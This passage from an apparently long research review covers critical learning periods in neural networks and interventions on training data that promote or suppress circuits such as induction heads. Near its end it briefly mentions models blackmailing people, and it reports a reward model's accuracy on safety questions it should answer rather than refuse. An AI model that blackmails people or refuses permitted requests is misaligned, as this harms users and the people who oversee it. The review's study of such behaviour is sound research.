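A longer blur also ends later, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of timing. Achille and colleagues therefore fixed the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. Blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the period of fastest learning, and little or none when it began late. The curve of damage against starting epoch resembled one from kittens that had one eye temporarily closed.

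Other disturbances show that the content of the early training matters, as well as its timing.

| Early disturbance | What it changes | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Removes fine detail | Severe |
| Upside-down images | Keeps fine detail but changes its orientation | Almost none |
| Shuffled category names | Changes only the answers | Almost none |
| Random noise instead of images | Removes everything | Some, but less than blur |

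Achille and colleagues explain that noise did less harm than blur because the network learned nothing about photographs from noise, but learned from blur that photographs have no fine detail. The network's first layer supports this explanation. After a long period of blurred images, it contained only filters for smooth patterns, and it failed to develop filters for fine ones even after the sharp images returned.

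Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, replicated the blur result and tested many other kinds of image corruption. At moderate strength, changes to brightness or color saturation left no lasting deficit, while pixelation lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. Random noise was among the most harmful corruptions at moderate strength but the least harmful of three at high strength, which fits the idea that partly misleading images do more harm than uninformative ones. Early blur may help in some conditions. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes a hypothesis that infants' poor eyesight helps them learn to recognize whole objects.

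### The rise and fall of Fisher information

Achille and colleagues also looked for a sign of the critical period inside undisturbed networks. They used the Fisher trace, the measure of sensitivity to small weight changes that Ji and colleagues later applied to Pythia-1B:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\,\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is a label sampled from the network's own predicted probabilities $p_w$, and the gradient $\nabla_w$ measures the rate of change with respect to the weights $w$. Changing or even removing a weight with low Fisher information has little effect on the output.

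The trace rose steeply in the first epochs and then fell, although accuracy kept improving slowly. The harm done by a fixed-length period of blurred training images followed almost the same curve. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as the network building strong connections and the fall as the network discarding redundant ones.

Measurements of individual layers suggest what goes wrong. In normal training, most of the Fisher information was in the middle layers. With blurred images, it moved to the upper layers, which handle the overall layout of an image. The middle layers partly recovered their share if the blur ended early, but if it ended late, the distribution hardly changed, however long the network then trained on sharp images.

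### Regularization early and late

Leaving out something useful can also disrupt training. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) varied the timing of regularization, a family of methods that help a network do well on new examples. They tested weight decay and data augmentation (randomly cropping and mirroring the training images).

In runs of 200 epochs, switching off either method after about epoch 100 had no measurable cost. Starting late was worse. When weight decay began at epoch 50 instead of at the start, test error rose from 5% to 7%, even though the network then trained with weight decay for the remaining 150 epochs. Golatkar and colleagues also applied weight decay for only 50 epochs at a time and compared the results with having none at all:

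| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1.92 points |
| 25–75 | 1.39 points |
| 50–100 | 0.24 points |

Data augmentation had no such sharp window and helped about equally throughout most of training. The critical period therefore depends on both the network and the intervention. Even weight decay doesn't always matter most early in training. In grokking, it removed the memorized solution thousands of epochs after the network had fitted its training data.

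Switching weight decay on or off late in training still moved the weights considerably, but it did not improve the networks' accuracy.

These runs also make Fisher information harder to use as a warning sign. Across networks trained with different timings of weight decay, the peak of the Fisher trace correlated strongly with final accuracy (0.92), while the trace at the end of training correlated only weakly (0.29). In the blur experiments, however, the damaged networks had the higher trace. A rising trace may therefore show that a network is in a sensitive stage, but not whether it is learning something useful.

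### Competition between pathways

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the simplest system that has a critical period. Their network has two separate pathways, like two eyes, and adds their outputs. Each pathway is a deep linear network, and the learning rate is constant.

Suppose the data contain one pattern of strength $s$, and each pathway has $D$ layers that all have the same weight, $w_A$ or $w_B$. The pathways then contribute $w_A^D$ and $w_B^D$, and pathway A learns according to

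$$\tau\frac{dw_A}{dt} = w_A^{D-1}\left(s - w_A^D - w_B^D\right)$$

with the matching equation for B. The term in parentheses is the part of the pattern that neither pathway has learned yet. Both pathways draw on it, so whatever A learns is no longer available to B. If there is more than one layer, a pathway also learns faster the larger it already is, which makes a head start grow.

For example, let $s = 1$ and let both pathways start with a contribution of 0.001. Without a disturbance, each ends at 0.5. Now suppose B can't learn until A reaches 0.1, after which both learn freely.

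| Layers in each pathway | A's final contribution | B's final contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With one layer, both pathways gain the same amount after the block ends, so A stays 0.099 ahead. With two layers, they grow by the same factor, so A stays 100 times larger. With three layers, A grows by a larger factor than the other pathway. If the block begins after both pathways have reached 0.5, it has no effect because there is nothing left to learn.

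Kleinman and colleagues simulated networks learning several patterns and found the same effects. An early block left A to learn every pattern, and a late one made no difference. A block in the middle of training affected only the patterns the network had not yet learned. Because deep linear networks learn strong patterns first, each pattern has its own critical period, and weaker patterns have later ones. If this carries over to larger models, developers shouldn't expect a single early critical period for everything a model learns.

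When Kleinman and colleagues blocked B early in training and also permanently prevented A from learning one pattern, B learned only that pattern. This matches a result in animals, where an eye that was closed early took over only the part of the visual field where the open eye was damaged.

This network computes the same function whichever pathway comes to dominate. Kleinman and colleagues tested whether early training can also harm behavior. They trained deep linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100 by 100 table, then of a second table with a simpler structure. With 2,000 known entries, long training on the first table left networks of two or more layers permanently worse at guessing the missing entries of the second. With 3,000 or more, a three-layer network recovered regardless of its earlier training. Early training had a lasting effect only when the data allowed many solutions,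 just as the parentheses training examples fitted two different rules.

### Locating the period during a run

Finding a critical period usually takes many complete runs. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, propose a way to detect its end during a single run. They treat all the network's weights as one long list, $\theta$, and measure how far its direction has turned from the initial weights $\theta^0$:

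$$1 - \frac{\theta^0 \cdot \theta^i}{\lVert\theta^0\rVert\,\lVert\theta^i\rVert}$$

where $i$ is the epoch. They scale time and distance by their maximum values and fit a straight line to each stretch of five epochs. When the slope of this line falls below 45 degrees, they declare the period over. This happens roughly when the weights start to turn more slowly than their average rate over the run.

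The practical aim is to save computation. The networks trained on three randomly altered copies of every image until the critical period ended, and on one copy after that. Using three copies improved accuracy by about one point in a 32-layer network. To check the method, Fukase and colleagues trained that network 200 times on CIFAR-10, switching to one copy at a different epoch each time. They judged epoch 24 to be the best compromise between accuracy and computation, and the 45-degree rule gave the same epoch. With a 50-layer network, the method reduced training time by between 49% and 66% on five datasets, and the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.0.

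The savings look large partly because the comparison run used three copies throughout. Switching at epoch 24 of 200 means processing $24 \times 3 + 176 = 248$ datasets' worth of images, which is 59% less than the 600 in the comparison run but 24% more than the 200 in an ordinary run with one copy. The method also finds when extra augmentation stops being worth the added computation, which may not be when a disturbance stops doing lasting harm.

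### Learning rate, plasticity and commitment

A network might fail to recover from an early disturbance for three quite different reasons.

| Explanation | What prevents recovery | A control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling learning rate | The weight updates have become too small | Keep the rate constant, or raise it again after the disturbance |
| Loss of plasticity | The network has become worse at learning anything new | Train it on an unrelated task and compare it with a fresh network |
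| Commitment | The network keeps building on what it learned early | Compare equally long disturbances that teach different things |

The learning rate is a serious concern in the blur experiments because it fell by 3% every epoch. A network that had trained on blurred images for 100 epochs began its normal training at less than 5% of the original rate, so although all the networks had 160 epochs of sharp images, those epochs weren't equally effective. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant rate and still found a critical period, though a longer one, which shows that the rate doesn't have to fall for one to appear. But their constant rate was only a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so the updates may have been too small throughout. Golatkar and colleagues' test with a constant rate was inconclusive, because the networks in it made nearly twice as many errors.

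In the more informative control, Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp images returned. This nearly eliminated the damage, and it fully eliminated a similar deficit in networks that had started training on only 1,000 images. Larger resets worked better than smaller ones. Most of the original effect is therefore better described as a sensitive period, since later training can undo the harm if the updates are large enough.

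When Pawlak blurred only some categories of image, networks later confused those categories with others, even though overall accuracy stayed high. Pawlak reports that resetting the learning rate helped less with these targeted deficits.

Researchers have studied loss of plasticity mostly in networks that learn a long series of tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) links it to growing weights and to "dead" units, whose output no longer varies. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) adds shifts in the inputs that units receive, and shows that these causes can act independently. None of these causes explains the blur results well. Networks that trained for just as long on upside-down images recovered, so prolonged training on the wrong data didn't by itself make them unable to learn. Kleinman and colleagues' linear networks had critical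 periods even with a constant learning rate and no units that could die.

The best explanation for blur's effect on a network is that the network commits to a solution. The learning rate largely determines whether it can leave that solution. Resetting the learning rate could not by itself have established that the network was committed, because larger updates might also help a network that had lost plasticity.

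*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that GPT-style models with more than 100 million parameters can lose plasticity, becoming less able to adapt to new text, even when the mixture of training data never changes. Larger models lose plasticity later, but the delay grows more slowly than model size. Han, Bordt and colleagues found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) that stronger weight decay during pretraining made models more adaptable, in some cases even when it made the pretrained model itself worse. A gradual loss of plasticity would make late interventions harder in general, but it wouldn't make a model keep any particular thing it had learned early.

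### Second languages

People who start learning a second language after early childhood usually end up less proficient, and adults who stop using their first language rarely lose it completely. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested for both effects in two types of transformer with about 130 million parameters. Some models trained on two languages alternately from the start. Others trained for six passes on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish, then for six passes on the same amount of English.

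Unlike people, models that started English late learned it at least as well as models that had seen it from the beginning. When the order was reversed, models that had learned English first forgot almost all of it, which is also unlike people. Extending the training to 48 passes per language didn't prevent the forgetting.

Constantinescu and colleagues then reduced plasticity on purpose. When the second language began, they added a penalty $R$ for moving the weights away from the values they had after the first:

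$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{second language}} + \lambda R$$

The penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, uses Fisher information to protect the weights that matter most for the first language. With a suitable strength $\lambda$, the models retained much of their first language and learned the second less well, which is broadly the human pattern. So engineers can build a critical period into a language model, but ordinary training didn't produce one.

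However, the models that learned the languages in sequence started the second language with a new optimizer, the procedure that computes the weight updates. If this also restarted the learning rate, it may have helped them as Pawlak's reset helped image classifiers. The experiment shows that a late start doesn't have to harm learning, but it doesn't rule out harm if the learning rate falls steadily across both languages.

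*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) reports a similar result for speech models. Models that began training on a second language later tended to distinguish its sounds better, and longer exposure to the first language didn't prevent models from forgetting it.

However, a forgotten language can still leave traces. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, imitated international adoption by training speech recognition models on one language and then switching abruptly to another. A model switched from German to French soon lost its German and ended with 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French. Yet the lowest four of its twelve encoder layers still organized German speech slightly more like a German model. When the researchers reintroduced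 German, the model reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than the French-only model. Swapping the lowest layers between the two models removed much of this advantage.

Plantinga and colleagues didn't reduce the learning rate late in training, so shrinking updates can't explain the traces. Exchanging layers also showed where the early learning survived, which is stronger evidence of commitment than accuracy alone. But the study varied only the length of exposure to the first language and always placed it at the start of training, so it can't show that the same exposure would have left a weaker trace later.

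### When a kind of data appears in pretraining

Experiments that move a block of data within pretraining come closer to testing the effect of timing. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a 135-million-parameter language model to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. They did this before pretraining, after it, or at one of three points during it, then fine-tuned each model to answer questions that require several linked facts.

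The exercise helped most at the very beginning of pretraining, where it raised scores by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. It helped less in the middle and not at all afterward. The early advantage lasted through 2.7 billion tokens of ordinary text, although the model was no better at predicting that text. Replacing the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, eliminated the benefit. In a smaller network, shuffling the trained weights within each layer's matrices removed most of the benefit, so the size of the weights alone did not explain it.

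This is good evidence that early data can have a lasting effect, but weaker evidence of a critical period. Every model saw the same total amount of text, so a model given the exercise late had less text left to train on afterward. It may have needed that later text to connect the exercise with language.

The same difficulty affects *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which varied when computer code entered the training of models with 70 and 160 million parameters. A mixture with 80% code gave the best results on code if it began early, but did much worse than a 10% mixture if it began after 105 billion tokens. The paper suggests that the models had lost plasticity by then. But the models also had less training left in which to adjust, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

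Some researchers call a period of training critical without having disrupted it. Van der Wal and colleagues call steps 10,000 to 100,000 of Pythia's training the "critical learning phase" because most performance gains occur then. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that scientific and technical texts contribute more during this phase than before it. This could help developers decide when to use such texts, but it doesn't show that leaving them out would do permanent harm.

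None of these pretraining studies identified the circuits that the early data changed. Shinnick and colleagues suggest studying their stack exercise because it is simple enough that researchers might decode the circuit it creates and follow that circuit through the rest of pretraining.

### What closes the window in a brain

In animals, dedicated molecular processes help end a critical period. In the visual cortex, for instance, a mesh of proteins and sugars forms around certain inhibitory neurons and limits further change. Experimenters have partly restored plasticity in adult rodents by dissolving this mesh with an enzyme.

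An artificial network has no such process unless engineers add one. The closest equivalents are a falling learning rate and penalties such as elastic weight consolidation, and engineers can reverse either by changing a setting. Achille and colleagues propose that the brain might lose physical connections because its early learning has settled, rather than the reverse. Their experiments make this conceivable but can't test it, because the set of connections in their networks is fixed.

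Researchers also draw opposite lessons from the language experiments. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that learning does not inevitably produce critical periods, which leaves room for an innate mechanism in people. Plantinga and colleagues argue that experience alone should be the default explanation, and that anyone who proposes a biological window must show what it adds. The two results are compatible because Constantinescu's concerns a model's final performance, while Plantinga's concerns traces inside the model.

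In alignment, the comparison with brains can make a model's tendencies seem more permanent than they are. Developers can't count on a critical period closing, as it does in brains, to protect a good tendency they introduce early, since the language models forgot their first language no matter how long they had practiced it. They also shouldn't assume that a harmful tendency they discover late is permanent, because a higher learning rate or more decisive data may still remove it.

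## Changing training data to promote or suppress a circuit

Blurring every image disturbs a whole network. Several research groups have instead tried to promote or suppress one specific mechanism as it forms, usually by changing the training data. They can often control how strongly the mechanism develops, but they have found it harder to show that the finished model relies on it or performs better because of it.

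### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

BERT learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. To predict the missing word in "builds ugly ___", one head may attend to the verb that needs an object and another to the adjective. Models trained in the ordinary way develop this syntactic attention abruptly, during a steep fall in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterward they start improving on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair.

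That order suggests that grammar depends on syntactic attention but doesn't prove it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, also compared 25 BERT models trained with different seeds and found no correlation between how closely attention followed grammar and how well the models did on BLiMP. They therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

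The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
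| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalizing syntactic attention throughout training damaged the models' grammar. They still kept about 70% of the usual advantage over guessing, which would score 50% on BLiMP, so they must have learned some grammar in another way. The penalty also applies to any head that attends to a grammatically related word, whatever the reason, so the damage may not come entirely from losing specialized heads. Rewarding syntactic attention made the models much worse at predicting text and no better at grammar.

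The gain from brief suppression was small. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, and the advantage was not significant in longer runs. They attribute the gain to competition between syntactic attention and another strategy, which uses a wider stretch of text and depends less on grammar. When they suppressed syntactic attention, this other strategy produced its own drop in loss at around step 6,000. Briefly letting the model learn the other strategy first seemed to help it learn both, and syntactic attention then appeared sooner and more strongly. After longer suppression, syntactic attention never showed its usual sharp rise.

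Models did worst when the penalty ended during the competing strategy's transition, rather than before or after it. The pattern was the same when the researchers tested every model 50,000 steps after its penalty ended, so a shortage of recovery time doesn't explain it. But longer penalties also ended later, so the results don't separate the effect of length from that of timing. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was a critical period. Its introduction suggests that the competing strategy's transition ends one, but an appendix rejects the term because models acquire syntactic attention as soon as the penalty ends.

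The study makes a good case for intervening during training rather than only ablating the finished model. Ablation shows that removing a component harms the model, but the component could be vestigial. It might have formed early and lost its purpose, yet become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it causes harm. Preventing the mechanism from forming tests whether the model needed it to learn.

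### The patterning equation

The BERT penalty worked because researchers already knew which attention pattern to penalize. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet propose a more general way to choose an intervention. They start from susceptibilities, which predict how measurements of a model's internals respond to a small change in the training data. These form a matrix $\chi$, with a row for each internal measurement and a column for each piece of data. If $dh$ lists small changes in the weight given to each piece of data, the predicted changes in the measurements are

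$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

Interpretability research reads this equation from right to left, asking how the model responds to data. Patterning starts with the desired internal change $d\mu$ and solves for the data:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

The symbol $\chi^{\dagger}$ denotes the pseudoinverse of $\chi$, which gives the smallest data change that would produce the target. If no change would produce the target exactly, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

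Suppose the goal is to raise one measurement by 1 using two kinds of text, with susceptibilities of 3 and 1. Adding 0.333 of the first kind or 1 of the second would do it. The pseudoinverse instead gives 0.3 of the first and 0.1 of the second. This also raises the measurement by $3 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.1 = 1$, and the overall change, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.316$, is the smallest possible. The amount of each kind of text changes in proportion to its susceptibility. With several measurements, the pseudoinverse also accounts for text that affects more than one of them.

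The equation is exact only for infinitesimal changes to a Bayesian posterior. Real interventions are much larger, and engineers train networks by gradient descent, so only experiments can show whether the method works in practice.

### Strengthening and weakening induction heads

The first experiment used the 3-million-parameter, two-layer model whose five stages Hoogland and colleagues had described. Its susceptibility matrix can be broken down into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern across the attention heads. The second-strongest pair links repeated sequences to the induction circuit. Its data pattern contrasts these sequences with word endings, and its head pattern contrasts the circuit with the rest of the model. According to the equation, reweighting each token by its score on this data pattern should strengthen or weaken the circuit.

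Wang and Murfet trained new models in which they multiplied the loss on the tokens most typical of induction by zero, one, two or four, with four seeds for each setting. With a multiplier of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a multiplier of two or four, they formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models trained with the ordinary loss typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of four often had three.

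The changes had drawbacks. When the researchers compared one model from each setting, the one with ordinary weights had the lowest loss on the original text. Removing the induction tokens also changed how the heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once, even though the researchers measured only enough text for about 4,000 steps and repeated it for up to 20,000.

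Researchers can also target induction with a simple rule, without patterning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model while ignoring the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context, which removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss. After 5,000 steps, the model continued a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that ignored the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the drop. The induction experiment is therefore a useful check that patterning finds the right data, but patterning's practical value would lie in mechanisms for which nobody can write such a rule.

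### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

The parentheses task is a harder test, in which a model can learn to check either nesting or equal counts. As before, high accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) sequences means the model checks nesting, and low accuracy means it checks counts.

Because both rules fit the training data perfectly, singular learning theory favors the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other. If the two rules' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in overall size, the patterning equation for promoting nesting reduces to

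$$dh \propto \chi^{\text{count}} - \chi^{\text{nest}}$$

so the examples to add are those that make counting more complex without doing the same to nesting. The researchers measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in 30 already trained models. They then compared the three models with the highest OOD accuracy with the three with the lowest. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

- **Almost nested:** a correctly nested sequence followed by two extra closing parentheses, such as `(()())))`. These were expected to raise the LLC of nesting and so promote counting.
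- **Almost equal:** a sequence whose counts differ by two and which spends at least as long with too many closing parentheses as with too many opening ones, such as `))()`. These were expected to raise the LLC of counting and so promote nesting.

The researchers wrote these descriptions themselves, by working out what the highest-scoring sequences had in common, and wrote programs to generate more sequences like them. For the almost-equal set, they skipped slightly more extreme examples that they found harder to interpret. They then trained 100 models on each version of the data.

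| Training data | Measured change in LLC | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

Extra almost-nested sequences worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. Extra almost-equal sequences moved the average in the intended direction, but they did so by making nesting simpler rather than making counting more complex, as predicted. This still shifted the gap between the two LLCs in favor of nesting.

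Wang and Murfet suggest that the intervention was too large for a linear approximation, which is plausible because they replaced 67% of the original "false" examples with new ones. They also note that almost-equal sequences were already fairly common, at roughly 3.7% of randomly generated sequences compared with 0.5% for almost-nested ones, which may explain the weaker effect. Either way, anyone using the method on a model that matters would need to measure the result rather than rely on the equation's prediction, because a similar error could just as easily reverse the outcome.

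The experiment is still the clearest case of steering in this literature. The two datasets moved the models in opposite directions, so a general effect of disturbing the data can't explain the results. More importantly, both rules label every added sequence "false", so the researchers changed how models treat unfamiliar inputs without showing them any example on which the rules disagree.

### Presence and load-bearing circuits

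The induction experiment measured whether induction heads formed but did not test whether the models relied on them. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) distinguishes between a circuit being present and being load-bearing. A circuit is present if measurements such as attention scores detect it, and load-bearing if removing it damages the behavior it is supposed to produce.

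The Bi-Induct method mixes short artificial snippets into ordinary pretraining text. Each snippet contains 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. One version repeats the tokens in the same order, another reverses them, and a third chooses the order at random for each snippet. At the start of training, a snippet precedes half of the natural texts, and this share falls steadily toward zero by the end. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Every model of a given size received the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

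In the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced induction activity in earlier layers and in slightly more heads. At 1 billion parameters, 12 of the highest-scoring heads in the model trained only on natural text had a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the best snippet-trained model. Sabry and Belz summarize the effect of the snippets as a reliable increase, which doesn't match their results at this largest size. The reversed snippets barely taught any model to copy backward.

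Few-shot performance, meaning accuracy on a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, did not reliably improve. On 14 standard benchmarks, the 1-billion-parameter models averaged 24.2% with natural text and at most 24.3% with snippets. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or naming the next item in a series, models of that size did clearly better with natural text. The snippets also made models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising loss by about 0.17 nats per token in the smallest models and 0.06 in the largest.

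To test whether the models relied on the circuits, Sabry and Belz removed the strongest induction head in each layer and tested the models again on the 19 simple tasks. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. Each cell gives the relative change in score after removing induction heads, followed by the change after removing random ones.

| Training data | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
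| Natural text only | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
| Same-order snippets | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| Reversed snippets | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| Mixed snippets | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

Removing induction heads did the most damage to the models trained on natural text alone, at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained on natural text depend more on their induction circuit. The control, which removed random heads instead, weakens this conclusion somewhat. In the smallest natural-text model, it improved the score by 17%, which suggests that these scores are noisy. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads leaves the natural-text model with the largest loss at 1 billion parameters (15.5 points, against 4.7 to 13.6 for the others), but not at 0.5 billion, where it loses 10.4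 points, less than the models trained on same-order snippets (14.1) or mixed ones (12.5).

A small loss is also ambiguous because snippets may have created several induction heads that can replace one another, as Sabry and Belz suggest. Removing one head per layer would then do little harm even if the model depended on induction as a whole, as happened in Singh and colleagues' network with eight interchangeable heads. Removing every induction head at once would show whether the snippet-trained models use the circuit less or have spread it over more heads.

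### Why the induction results differ

Patterning made induction heads form sooner and score higher. Bi-Induct produced stronger heads in small models but did not improve performance. These results are compatible because Wang and Murfet counted the appearance of the circuit as success, while Sabry and Belz also required that the model benefit. With both methods, promoting induction worsened the loss on ordinary text.

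The interventions also differed. Patterning changed the weight of repeated sequences in real text, where copying helps prediction. Bi-Induct added random tokens unlike anything else in the data, so a model might have handled them with heads it rarely used elsewhere. Patterning's most dramatic effect also came from suppression, which Bi-Induct didn't attempt. It may be easier to deprive a circuit of the data it needs than to make a model depend on it more than natural text already does.

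*Mechanistic Data Attribution* appears at first to conflict with Bi-Induct. The researchers traced induction heads in small Pythia models to particular training examples, many of them repetitive LaTeX or XML. They then deleted or repeated the most influential examples, up to 10% of the total, during the part of training when the heads form. Deleting these examples delayed the heads' formation and repeating them sped it up, while doing the same with random examples had no such effect. The researchers also report that in-context learning rose and fell with the heads.

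The disagreement comes largely from two meanings of "in-context learning". *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used a version of Olsson and colleagues' score, which measures how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. Bi-Induct measured few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying, the Olsson score got worse over training, but the model still learned few-shot tasks whose answers can't be copied, such as naming a country's capital. It averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers also kept the answer out of the worked examples, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

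Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training. The main comparison used a single seed, but it is strong evidence that few-shot learning of this kind can begin without a sudden rise in induction heads. An intervention was needed to show that the timing seen in earlier checkpoints was misleading. In those checkpoints, the induction transition coincided with a gain in in-context learning, and many researchers took this as the origin of few-shot ability in general.

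### How much depended on watching training

Most of these successes required less knowledge of development than their subject suggests.

| Study | What guided the intervention | When it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Learning curves from earlier runs | From the start until a chosen step |
| Wang and Murfet | Susceptibilities of trained models | Throughout training |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | The known period when induction heads form | Only during that period |
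| Sabry and Belz | The known function of the circuit | From the start, then fading out |
| Şahin and colleagues | The known function of the circuit | Throughout training |

For the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in the original model after training it. They do not name the checkpoint, but the analysis they build on comes from the end of the run. Baker and colleagues measured per-token susceptibilities at step 49,900 of 50,000, and *Embryology of a Language Model* used the same checkpoint for its map of the finished model. The induction circuit had formed more than 30,000 steps earlier. For the parentheses task, the measurements also came from finished models.

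Patterning targeted a data pattern that had grown more prominent as the induction circuit formed. Tracking this growth helped with interpretation because it supported the idea that the pattern and the circuit were connected. But the finished model also provided evidence of the connection, since the pattern separated induction heads from other heads and gave distinctive scores to repeated tokens. Patterning could probably have chosen the same intervention from the final checkpoint alone.

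Wang and Murfet also fixed every change to the data before the new runs began. They left an online version for future work. It would measure a model as it trains and adjust the data in response. They hope that adjusting the data during a few short stages would be enough, with ordinary data completing the structure, and that this would reduce the cost, but their experiments don't test this.

In the method's largest application so far, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026, *Patterning in Practice*) also diagnosed a finished model before retraining. They worked on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores chatbot responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. The model favored long and heavily formatted responses. They measured how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the model's loss on a benchmark, reweighted the comparisons and trained again. Accuracy rose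 from 42.4% to 56.6% when the wrong response had the more elaborate style, and fell by about as much when the right response did. Removing a bias toward style should have both effects, but together they left the benchmark average almost unchanged.

The method had one serious side effect. On safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse, accuracy fell by 44.1 points when the right response had the more elaborate style. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 comparisons in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal, because the method had sharply reduced their weight. Restoring the normal weights cut the drop to 13.3 points without weakening the main result. Such problems are easier to trace when acting through data, since each weight belongs to an example that people can read. But the experiment targeted the model's loss on a benchmark, so it steered a behavior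 without identifying any circuit behind it.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* made the most direct use of how a circuit develops, because it needed earlier checkpoints to find the period when induction heads form. But influential examples from other parts of training worked as well as those from that period. The heads also kept developing when the model learned from only 5% of the examples in that period, and models with deleted or repeated examples eventually reached similar induction scores. By that measure, temporarily changing the data affected when the circuit formed but not how strong it became. Patterning's near-total suppression lasted because the researchers never restored the missing data.

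The evidence that timing matters comes mainly from BERT, where the best and worst moments to lift the penalty differed by a few thousand steps. Chen and colleagues got the idea for brief suppression from learning curves, but found the best moment by training models with the penalty lifted at many different times. Nobody has yet applied a data intervention of a fixed size at a moment chosen from live measurements of a circuit and compared the result with applying the same intervention at a random moment or spreading it over the whole run.

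## Safety interventions early and late in training

Developers care more about whether a model refuses dangerous requests or blackmails people than about whether it has induction heads. Several research groups have tested whether the timing of safety interventions during training affects how long such good behavior lasts. Most add or remove whole categories of text rather than targeting a circuit. They judge success by how the model behaves after post-training, after further fine-tuning (continued training on a smaller dataset), or under attack.

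### Starting safety data at different points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. To create safety data, they rewrote some harmful web pages to explain why the content is dangerous and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses to help. In some runs they also scattered a warning tag through harmful text. Some models received this data from the start, while others first trained only on safe text for 20% or 60% of pretraining. Another model trained only on safe text throughout.

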